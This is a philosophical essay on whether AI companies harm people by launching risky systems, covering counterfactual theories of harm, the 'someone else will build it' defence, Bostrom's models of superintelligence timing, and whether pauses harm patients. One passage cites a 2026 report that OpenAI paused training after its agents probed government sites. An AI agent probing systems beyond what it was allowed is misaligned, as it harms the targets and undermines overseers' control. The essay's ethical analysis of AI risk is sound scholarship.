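Even if A's system would replace B's, the argument relies on what many philosophers regard as the worst defect of the counterfactual account. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a Wisconsin case from 1927, two fires that started separately joined and burned down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Whoever started each fire could say that the house would have burned down without it, so on the counterfactual account, neither person seems to have harmed the owner.

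Perry changes the case so that only one fire reaches the house. The first fire burns some of the fuel in the path of the second and so stops it, though the second would otherwise have reached the house at exactly the same moment. The owner is never worse off than he would have been without the first fire. Perry still thinks it indisputable that whoever set the first fire harmed the owner.

The original case is overdetermined because two sufficient causes both operate. Perry's variant is a case of preemption because one cause operates and prevents the other from operating. If A launches its system and B then abandons its own, A is like the person who set the first fire.

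Perry says that in his variant the law would make the first fire-setter pay if someone had set the second fire wrongfully, but perhaps not otherwise, and he thinks the law is right. Without such a rule, two arsonists could each avoid liability by pointing to the other, and the owner would get nothing. A court that followed this rule would not let A avoid paying because B would have launched the same system, if B's launch would have been wrongful. An AI company that calls its rival reckless therefore weakens its own defense. The rule is about compensation, though, so someone could accept it and still deny that A harmed anyone.

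The companies' situation also differs from the fires because B's system would have had only a 12% chance of killing the woman. If A's system kills her and the two dangers are independent, she would probably have survived B's launch. Under the counterfactual account, A then has no excuse *ex post*, even though its launch improved her prospects by 1.2 years. A has the fire-setter's excuse only if B's system would have killed her too. That might be true if both companies used the same methods and nobody knew how to control the result. It would probably be false if she died because of a mistake that only A made.

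### A worse act by the same agent

Alastair Norcross gives an example in which the agent himself would otherwise have done something worse. A furious basketball coach chokes a philosopher, partly crushing her windpipe and permanently damaging her voice. If he had not used what he had learned about managing his anger, he would have dismembered her. On the simple counterfactual account, choking her benefited her. Ben Bradley objects that this account would let someone turn attacks into benefits merely by becoming a lunatic who would otherwise have done much worse.

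Klocksiem's version of the account, on which the comparison depends on context, doesn't seem to help. Immerman points out that the choking still seems harmful when the speaker has just mentioned the dismemberment, which makes that alternative as prominent as possible. Fred Feldman would distinguish the coach's choking the philosopher from his attacking her. She would have been worse off if he had not choked her, but better off if he had not attacked her. Immerman thinks this answer is better but still wrong, because the choking itself was a serious harm.

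An AI company could offer the coach's excuse. Suppose A launches its system with a 10% risk, and would otherwise have launched an untested version with a 15% risk. The woman could have expected 51 years with the untested version, so by the simple formula, A's launch benefits her by 3 years. Few people would accept this, because A could have launched neither version. If A cites B's plans instead, it may be citing something it could not have prevented. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether A could have prevented the alternative.

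### Pro tanto harm without overall harm

Hanna thinks the difference is decisive because the coach acted freely and so could have refrained from trying to hurt the philosopher at all. Hanna therefore compares the choking with what would have happened if the coach hadn't tried to hurt her. On his revised account, a free act harms someone overall if they would have been better off had the agent not freely acted on the same fundamental intention. The coach intended both to hurt the philosopher and to restrain himself. Hanna treats the intention to hurt her as fundamental because it explains both what the coach did and what he would otherwise have done. If the coach had so little control that choking her was the only way to stop himself from dismembering her, Hanna thinks the choking would have benefited her overall.

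Hanna keeps the simple comparison when the alternative is something another person would have done. In one case he discusses, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna says the heart attack was a *pro tanto* harm but not an overall harm if it was no more painful than the cannonball would have been. Even Bradley, who uses the case against the counterfactual account, grants that Batman would have little reason to care which killed him. Hanna gives the same verdict when one person's free act preempts another's. If A's system kills the woman moments before B's would have, A has done her *pro tanto* harm but no overall harm. If B would have launched its system a year later, A has deprived her of a year of life.

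It is hard to explain why a painless death would be even a *pro tanto* harm here, because death normally harms people by depriving them of a future, and the woman would have lost hers anyway. Hanna answers that an event can be a *pro tanto* harm if it belongs to a group of events that together deprive someone of something good. His reply therefore depends on an account of how events can harm people together.

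Immerman objects to the use of fundamental intentions. Suppose the coach believes that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If he had not tried to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to improve her with the bat, which would have been even worse for her. On Hanna's account, choking her was then not an overall harm. The objection seems stronger for companies, which rarely intend to hurt anyone. Suppose A launched its system for profit but would otherwise have launched a more dangerous one for prestige. Its fundamental intention would then have been different, so on Hanna's account, A might be able to use the coach's excuse after all.

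### Harming together

Jedenheim Edling (2021) explains in *A new principle of plural harm* that some philosophers appeal to plural harm in cases like these because the victim has evidently suffered harm, and although no single event made her worse off, several events together did. Like Parfit's definition, Feit's counts only the smallest group of events without which she would have been better off.

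In an example from Immerman, a mafia boss orders two killers to murder a witness. One gives the witness a toxin that knocks him out, and the other then stabs him to death. Without the toxin, the witness would have been conscious during the stabbing, and without the stabbing, he would have woken up in agony and died hours later. So each killer made the death less painful than it would have been if only the other had acted, although the witness would have lived if neither had. Immerman says that the two acts together harmed the witness. He leaves open whether each act is also a harm and, if so, how to divide the harm between them.

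In the invented case, A's launch benefits the woman by 1.2 years compared with B's. But if A had not launched and B had not been ready to, both would have waited, so A's launch and B's readiness together harm her by 5 years. This counts B as part of the group that harms her even though it launched nothing, just as Hanna includes the cannonball in the group that harmed Batman because it would have killed him if the heart attack had not.

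Feit's definition can imply that a company harms no one by building a system if it builds only because its rival would. Suppose that A would have waited if B had not been ready to launch. Then B's readiness is enough by itself to make the woman lose 5 years, so the smallest group contains only B's readiness and not A's launch, even if A's system kills her. It's hard to believe that only B harmed her, since B never launched anything and A had a choice. Some people may still welcome this result because B pressured A to launch.

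The group can also extend beyond A and B. Suppose that a third company, C, would launch with a 15% risk if neither A nor B did. Without A and B, the woman could then expect 51 years, so together they benefit her by 3 years. To find a group that harms her, we have to add C and anyone else who would have taken C's place. Carlsmith mentions potential entrants to the race who seem determined to go ahead whatever others do. If there are many of them, it may be true that the whole group harms her, but this gives A little guidance, because A cannot make the whole group stop.

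*Plural harm* rejects Jedenheim Edling's principle as well as Feit's, and gives general reasons to doubt that any appeal to plural harm can solve the problem.

### What actually killed her

In Perry's variant, the first fire burned down the house and the second burned nothing, so Perry can say that whoever caused the first fire harmed the owner. On his view, harm results from a causal process, and a fire that never reached the house is not part of that process. Likewise, if A's system kills the woman, A harmed her whatever B planned to build, though B's plans may affect what A owes her family.

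This reply depends on which theory of causation is true. On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The house would have burned down anyway, so on that theory the first fire did not cause it to burn down, and the problem returns. Zhou avoids this result by assuming that such theories are false, and points out that philosophers have developed alternatives that better fit our ordinary judgements about causes. The assumption is reasonable, since almost everyone would say that the first fire burned down the house.

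Immerman raises a different problem. He thinks that if someone is about to die and I kill them slightly less painfully, I do not harm them at all, and he suggests that this is why many philosophers accept assisted suicide. It would then be strange if killing them in exactly the way they were about to die harmed them enormously. A defender of the causal reply can say that both killings are harms, and that assisted suicide is acceptable because the patient asks for it, whereas the woman never asked A for anything.

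People who argue about Anthropic online disagree in much the same way. Critics say that other people's plans to murder a man don't make it permissible for you to try, even if your attempt is a little less likely to succeed. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The critics answer that a surgeon may not operate on a stranger without consent, however good the odds. The surgeon is the better comparison in one respect, because an AI company does not intend to kill anyone. But the critics are right that a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent as well as good odds to justify operating.

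### Doing nothing when a rival is ready

Immerman's worse-than-nothing account easily explains why the coach harms the philosopher, because she would have been better off if he had done nothing to her. But it implies that company A does not harm people by building a system if a rival would have built the same one anyway. Immerman imagines that he and Rivaille belong to rival gangs, each of which has ordered the murder of a politician called Paul. Immerman kills Paul, knowing that Rivaille will do it if he does not. Paul would have died even if Immerman had done nothing, so on this account Immerman did not harm him.

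Immerman admits that it may seem wrong at first to say the gangster did not harm his victim. He replies that the usual counterfactual account gives the same result, and that the killing is hard to distinguish from a failed rescue. Suppose a rescuer pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which kills her. Most people would not say that he harmed her, since she was about to die. But they might be reluctant to call this harm because he was trying to save her, and the gangster had no such aim. A company that really is trying to reduce the danger resembles the rescuer more than a company that wants to win the market does.

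One might object that the gangster could have warned the police. Immerman replies that this would have benefited Paul, and that failing to benefit someone is not harming them. On this reasoning, A does not harm the woman by failing to negotiate a delay with B or to support a law that would bind them both. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to support the right sort of effort to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Immerman could agree that a company that refused would be acting very badly, but he would have to explain why without appealing to harm.

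The table compares the replies. In the last column, A's system kills the woman and B's would have killed her on the same day.

| Account | The coach chokes the philosopher | A's system kills the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual account | Benefit | No harm |
| Hanna's revised account | Overall harm | *Pro tanto* harm only |
| Feit's plural harm | Benefit | No harm by A alone, but harm by A and B together if both would otherwise have waited |
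| Causal reply | Harm | Harm |
| Worse-than-nothing account | Harm | No harm by A alone, but harm by A and B together if both would otherwise have waited |

Of the five replies, only the causal one counts A's act, taken alone, as a harm without qualification. It seems to me the best of them for judging A after a death, because it treats A as we would treat the person who set the first fire. It is less useful to A's directors when they are deciding whether to launch, because they need to know what B will do.

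### How sure A has to be about B

A's defence assumes that B would certainly build. Suppose instead that B would follow A's example and wait with probability *q*. The woman can expect 59 years if both wait and 52.8 if A waits but B builds, so if A waits she can expect 59*q* + 52.8(1 − *q*) years. This is more than the 54 she can expect from A's launch if *q* is above about 19%. So A's launch can harm her *ex ante* even if B would probably have built.

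If A abstained, that might also slow B down without stopping it. If B launched two years later and used the time to reduce its risk from 12% to 10%, she would have two certain years and a 90% chance of 58 more, for an expected total of 54.2 years, which is slightly better than if A launched. Critics of the "someone else will build it" argument therefore don't have to show that AI development would end without a particular company. Some argue that small teams with unpopular ideas made many of the important breakthroughs, which others might not have made for years. Others think that if a leading company closed for ethical reasons, it would alarm the public and its competitors' employees. Defenders of the argument expect the remaining companies to carry on much as before.

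The estimates of risk matter just as much. Suppose that A and B each believe that their own system has a 10% risk and the other's has 12%. Each can conclude that it benefits the woman by 1.2 years, but they can't both be right. If the true figures are 12% for A and 10% for B, A's launch harms her by 1.2 years. A company has motives to think itself more careful than its rival, and an error of two percentage points in each estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion.

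Carlsmith considers an argument for stopping AI development that does not depend on one company directly influencing another. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by competing but all do worse than if they had cooperated. Some decision theorists think that in such cases you should follow the policy you would want everyone who reasons like you to follow, which here would be to stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they would continue even if everyone else agreed to stop, so their decisions are not correlated with Anthropic's in the way the argument requires. He concludes that Anthropic should not necessarily shut down alone, but thinks a time may come when it should.

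### Evidence from 2026

A policy change at Anthropic in 2026 offers some evidence about whether one company's restraint changes what others do. In February, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This shows how Anthropic expects to respond to its rivals, but not how they would respond to Anthropic. Such policies can weaken the argument that someone else would build the system anyway. If B had the same policy and A were its only close competitor, A's stopping would give B the significant lead it needs before it will consider pausing.

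Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their own work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

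These pauses show that leading companies can stop valuable work when they think it is dangerous. They are weak evidence about rivals, because each company had its own safety problems, and the overlap in August does not show that either was following the other. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), so OpenAI's restraint did not stop everyone else. But Google had presumably been working on the model for months, so the announcement is not evidence of what Google would do if a competitor stopped for years.

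The clearest sign of influence came after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). So one company's action seems to have changed what a rival promised to do. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product, and OpenAI's pledge does not show that its conduct has changed.

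Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development depends on other companies agreeing, and not all of them did. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models. A conditional offer like Amodei's can show that a company would prefer a joint delay to a race, but not that it would keep its word if the others accepted or wait if they refused.

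On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord shows that these companies can all agree to the same terms at once, as a joint delay would require. But it is voluntary, has no legal force and does not require anyone to wait. No leading developer has dropped out of the race for good, so nobody has seen how the others would react. If one person puts the chance that B would have waited at 5% and another at 30%, the evidence from 2026 cannot settle which is right. On the counterfactual account, they must then disagree about whether A's launch harmed the woman's prospects.

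## Whether people who will die of ageing anyway are harmed by a gamble on superintelligence

A company can defend building superintelligence by arguing that the people it puts at risk will otherwise die of ageing or disease, and that superintelligence could give them far longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out this argument in detail and concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the people alive today.

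On the counterfactual account, killing people who will die of ageing anyway still harms them, because it takes away the years they had left. But ageing limits how many years they can lose. A woman who can expect 40 more years loses those 40 if superintelligence kills her, but she may gain hundreds if it does not.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom replies to people who want to pause or ban the development of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should enforce a global ban. Others think that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify stopping indefinitely. Bostrom answers that one could equally say if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and he expects new technologies other than AI to make the world more dangerous. He therefore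 thinks that there is no risk-free baseline and that we have to choose between paths with their own dangers.

Critics such as Hunt and Yampolskiy have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. He imagines a patient with advanced coronary disease who can expect to live several more months, with a gradually rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

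In the Russian roulette analogy, someone who refuses the gamble survives, whereas in Bostrom's heart surgery analogy, a patient who refuses dies within months. Ageing, like the disease in Immerman's Slow Decline, does not result from the company's act, so the baseline should include it, and in that respect Bostrom's analogy is better. But a patient with months to live is much more like a frail man of ninety than a healthy child, who could wait decades for a safer attempt.

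### Launching now or never

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country if superintelligence is launched. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

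Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom also gives a more general condition, which allows for changes in how good life is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The yearly death rate is *m*₀ without superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If a death rate stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If life is equally good before and after, the fraction is 40/1,400, or about 3%, which leaves a threshold of about 97%.

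Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence adds 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60. The threshold is then 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also becomes twice as good. The invented case of company A has the same lifespans, and so the same threshold.

These thresholds assume that the worst outcome is a quick death. Critics online have pointed out that superintelligence might keep people alive in misery, for example by letting a few powerful people enslave everyone else. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the 1,400 years after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom notes that superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building such a system could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

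### Choosing when to launch

In his later models, Bostrom allows for a delay during which safety research reduces the risk. If *S* is a person's chance of surviving until the launch, and *p* is the risk at that time, then

expected years = (1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *S* × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch, and the second is the time she can expect to live after it. A longer delay lowers *p*, but it also lowers *S*, because she may die of something else while she waits.

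Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Another year of research then removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But a person with a 2.5% chance of dying during that year also loses about 2 points from her 80% chance of reaching the new era. The gain and loss nearly balance, so the best delay is short. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of research removes 5 points while ordinary mortality lowers her chance by little more than 1 point, so it is worth waiting much longer.

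The table gives the best delays in several versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In every case, safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year.

| What the model counts | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all equally | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
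| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less in a longer life | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the further away it is. It usually favours waiting, because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries ahead while the danger is immediate. In the choice between launching now and never launching, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest tolerable risk under Bostrom's assumptions from 97% to about 44%. But discounting can favour launching sooner if life would be much better after the launch, because an earlier improvement counts for more.

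The last row allows for the possibility that people value ten extra years more in a life of 30 years than in one of 1,390. As Bostrom observes, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately.

Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many versions of this model, the best policy is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should base the launch date on the results, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly.

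Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to survive that long. Online critics object that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would change the baseline for his argument. He agrees that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay, but notes that progress so far has been slow.

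Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what anyone should do. He opens the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. He stresses that nobody controls the timing of superintelligence, and that a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful countries or become a permanent ban. But in one version of the paper he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the other it only "becomes plausible". The weaker claim is easier to defend because the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

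### Comparing a launch today with a launch in five years

The 97% threshold applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. The following example uses Bostrom's formula and life expectancies but isn't his. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk, and that five years of safety research would cut this to 5%.

If superintelligence is launched today, a person has an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years, which gives 1,120 expected years. If it is launched in five years, someone with a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 has about an 88% chance of surviving until then. She can expect to live 4.7 years before the launch, and if she survives until then, she has a 95% chance of living another 1,400. Her total is about 1,178 expected years.

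| Alternative to launching today | Expected years under the alternative | Effect of launching today at a 20% risk | Risk above which launching today harms her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launching | 40 | Benefit of 1,080 years | 97% |
| Launching in five years at a 5% risk | 1,178 | Harm of 58 years | 16% |

So on the counterfactual account, the same launch is either an enormous benefit or a harm, depending on what would have happened without it. A company that cites the 97% figure assumes that if it doesn't build superintelligence now, nobody ever will. Few people who want more time for safety research are asking that it never be built.

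The assumed death rate of 1 in 40 people a year also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. That rate implies over 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to only about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of a world population of just over 8 billion. A constant rate implies that a schoolchild is as likely to die this year as her grandmother, whereas most deaths occur in old age. The assumption matters little if the alternative is never launching, because that comparison depends only on average lifespan, but it matters a great deal if the alternative is a short delay.

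At the actual rate, about 4% of the people alive today would die in the next five years, rather than 12%. The average person could then expect about 1,280 years if the launch were in five years, and launching now would be better only if today's risk were below about 8%. Bostrom's recommended delays would change too. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months at his death rate, but more than eight years at a rate of 1%, which allows for the ageing of the people now alive.

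All of this assumes that the company's rivals would wait too.

### Who gains and who loses

Even if the average is correct, some people can still lose. Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years to each person's life. For people of different ages, the table shows the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, and how a 30% risk would affect them.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Years left if the launch succeeds | Break-even risk | Effect of a launch with a 30% risk |
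|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elderly man | 8 | 28 | 71% | Benefit of 11.6 years |
| An average person | 40 | 60 | 33% | Benefit of 2 years |
| A child | 70 | 90 | 22% | Harm of 7 years |

This launch benefits the average person, but that doesn't justify it to the child's parents, because it lowers their daughter's life expectancy by 7 years.

If the launch would bring everyone 1,400 years, age makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. The elderly man breaks even at a risk of 99% and the child at 95%. But their interests still differ on whether to wait. Suppose again that a five-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Launching today gives each of them about 1,120 expected years. With the delay, the man can expect about 670 years if he has an even chance of surviving the five years, while the child, who will almost certainly survive them, can expect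 about 1,335. Compared with waiting, launching today benefits him by about 450 years and harms her by about 215.

The benefits might also reach only some people. If only one person in ten ever received the treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77%. But people who knew they would never receive the treatments would bear the risk without any benefit, so any risk would harm them.

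Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. He argues that if social policy should give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, as prioritarians believe, the best launch date is probably earlier than his other models suggest. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

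This argument depends on who counts as worse off. The elderly have priority if it is the people with the fewest years left, and the young do if it is the people who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely for having lived less time. He finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans, which would give the two equal claims.

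On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young would then have much more to lose than the old, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom suspects that this view is attractive only because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

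### What people value besides a longer life

Many people would refuse the gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for considering people's wellbeing but mostly ignoring their preferences. He thinks the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to impose a risk of this size on people on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want.

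He offers no survey to support his guess about what people would accept. If he is right, whether the gamble harms them depends partly on which theory of wellbeing is correct. On a desire theory, extra centuries may do little for someone who does not want them, but on a hedonist theory she could be better off with a gamble she would refuse.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When critics raised a similar point online, Bostrom replied that the patient in his surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He added that the processes that decide when superintelligence arrives will probably not be fully legitimate, so the practical question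 is how people can influence them. This reply does not show that anyone may take the gamble on other people's behalf, even if it would be good for them.

Other critics say that people care about their children as well as themselves. Bostrom answered that his paper covers this. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out. They need not do so within a particular family. In the example with a 20-year gain and a 30% risk, a grandmother with 8 years left gains 11.6 years on average, while her grandchild loses 7. She will oppose the launch if she cares about the child's years more than 1.7 times as much as her own.

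The reply also doesn't cover children who are not yet born. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that people who are not purely selfish can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but that this offers no protection against extinction. If everyone alive today dies of old age, their descendants can continue their families, countries and projects, which is impossible if everyone dies at once. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

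Even a modest concern for people who do not yet exist can greatly change the result of Bostrom's formula. One critic supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula then allows a delay of nearly eleven years rather than eight months. The longer delay lowers the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.

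Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry to build superintelligence, and the modest one that hurrying would be best if only existing people mattered. Bostrom told his online critics that he does not endorse this person-affecting perspective as a complete view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He conceded that people might well quote the paper in the way the critics feared. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

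A critic replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether there are any. Most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. The critic also pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. These are good reasons not to base policy on the person-affecting perspective alone, but they do not show that the gamble harms existing people, except to the extent that humanity's survival is part of what makes their own lives go well.

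Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that the launch kills. On that reading, his simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people while the rest live 1,400 years. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases. One critic objected that almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, and that the first is even worse because it might leave no survivors to have descendants.

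Bostrom answered that his model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people object to the lottery because it leaves the survivors so much better off than the victims. The distinction between killing and allowing might help defend a government's decision not to interfere with AI companies. It does much less to defend a company that launches the system itself, because the company would have killed anyone who died, like the poisoner whose doses might have failed.

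## Whether restricting AI harms the people it would have cured

People who want AI developed quickly often argue that slowing it down kills patients. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that if people stop an AI system from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". Murder is a much stronger charge than harm because it normally requires an intent to kill or seriously injure someone, which a legislator who votes for a pause to save lives does not have.

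The weaker claim, that a pause would harm patients, doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and it is still common. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster development largely because he expects it to benefit billions of people alive today, partly through quicker medical progress. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause partly because it considers AI key to medical breakthroughs.

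People disagree about how much medicine a pause would delay. Barnett compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies. A reader commenting on the online essay *The costs of caution* argues that restricting large language models need not delay medical AI that works differently, but concedes that a language model might one day automate medical research. Even if a pause would delay a cure, it might not count as harming the people who die waiting.

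### An argument about a blocked cure

Readers of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence argued online in 2026 about whether restricting AI harms the people it would have cured. A commenter who favours faster development wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. The commenter gave the example of a cancer patient who dies because someone prevented the development of a cure. In the commenter's view, calling the cure a "forgone benefit" makes no difference to the patient.

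A critic answered that the patient could sue a factory whose carcinogen gave him cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency that refused to fund her. The accelerationist replied that the scientist merely declines to help, whereas a government that pauses AI uses force to stop companies from helping. The accelerationist compared this to harming a patient by holding a surgeon at gunpoint so that she can't save him.

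The critic agreed about the surgeon but denied that force explains the harm. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms her patient, though nobody forced her to. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people who might have used her discoveries. These are good counterexamples to the idea that force turns a missed benefit into a harm. Whether force needs a special justification is a separate question.

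The point about lawsuits is weaker, since courts might reject a claim simply because nobody can prove which patients a cancelled project would have saved. The critic added that it would be wrong to take revenge on whoever made the scientist retire, and that patients have no right to the results of her work unless public money has already paid for it. But it would also be wrong to take revenge on someone who injured an attacker in self-defence, even though that person has certainly done harm. This evidence concerns rights and blame more than harm.

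The critic then conceded that a patient who dies does suffer a harm, but maintained that the disease is responsible for it, not the regulators. The critic objected to the word "harm" because people expect a much stronger defence of a policy that harms than of one that fails to prevent a harm, so the word places an extra burden on supporters of regulation. The critic preferred to say that a pause costs lives, and observed that Bostrom seems careful to write about costs. Bostrom does say that badly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good", but he may have meant little by this stock phrase. The critic admitted that even "costs lives" treats faster development as the default from which we count losses.

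### The golf clubs

The counterfactual account seems to support the accelerationist, since the patient would have been better off without the pause. But many philosophers think the account reaches this conclusion too easily, because it counts every failure to benefit someone as harming them. This objection is called the omission problem. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them, which Bradley finds implausible.

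Hanna replies that the account does not turn every missed benefit into a harm. It applies to events, and something that never happens may not be an event. Even deciding not to give someone a present may do no harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it, and Robin still would not have got the car. A company that briefly considers making a malaria drug and drops the idea may likewise harm nobody, whereas a company that cancels a drug it was about to produce probably harms the patients who would have taken it.

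Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin a little by keeping the clubs. He argues that the Joker harms Robin, but only by getting Batman to change his mind. If the Joker's act is harmful because of its effect on Robin, then Batman's change of mind is harmful too, because it has the same effect. Hanna suspects that we are reluctant to say this because we more readily call an act harmful when we disapprove of it. He also separates the size of a harm from its moral importance. If Batman had planned to give Robin a fortune, changing his mind would do Robin a large harm, but Batman could still be entitled to keep his money, and the Joker would still have no right to interfere.

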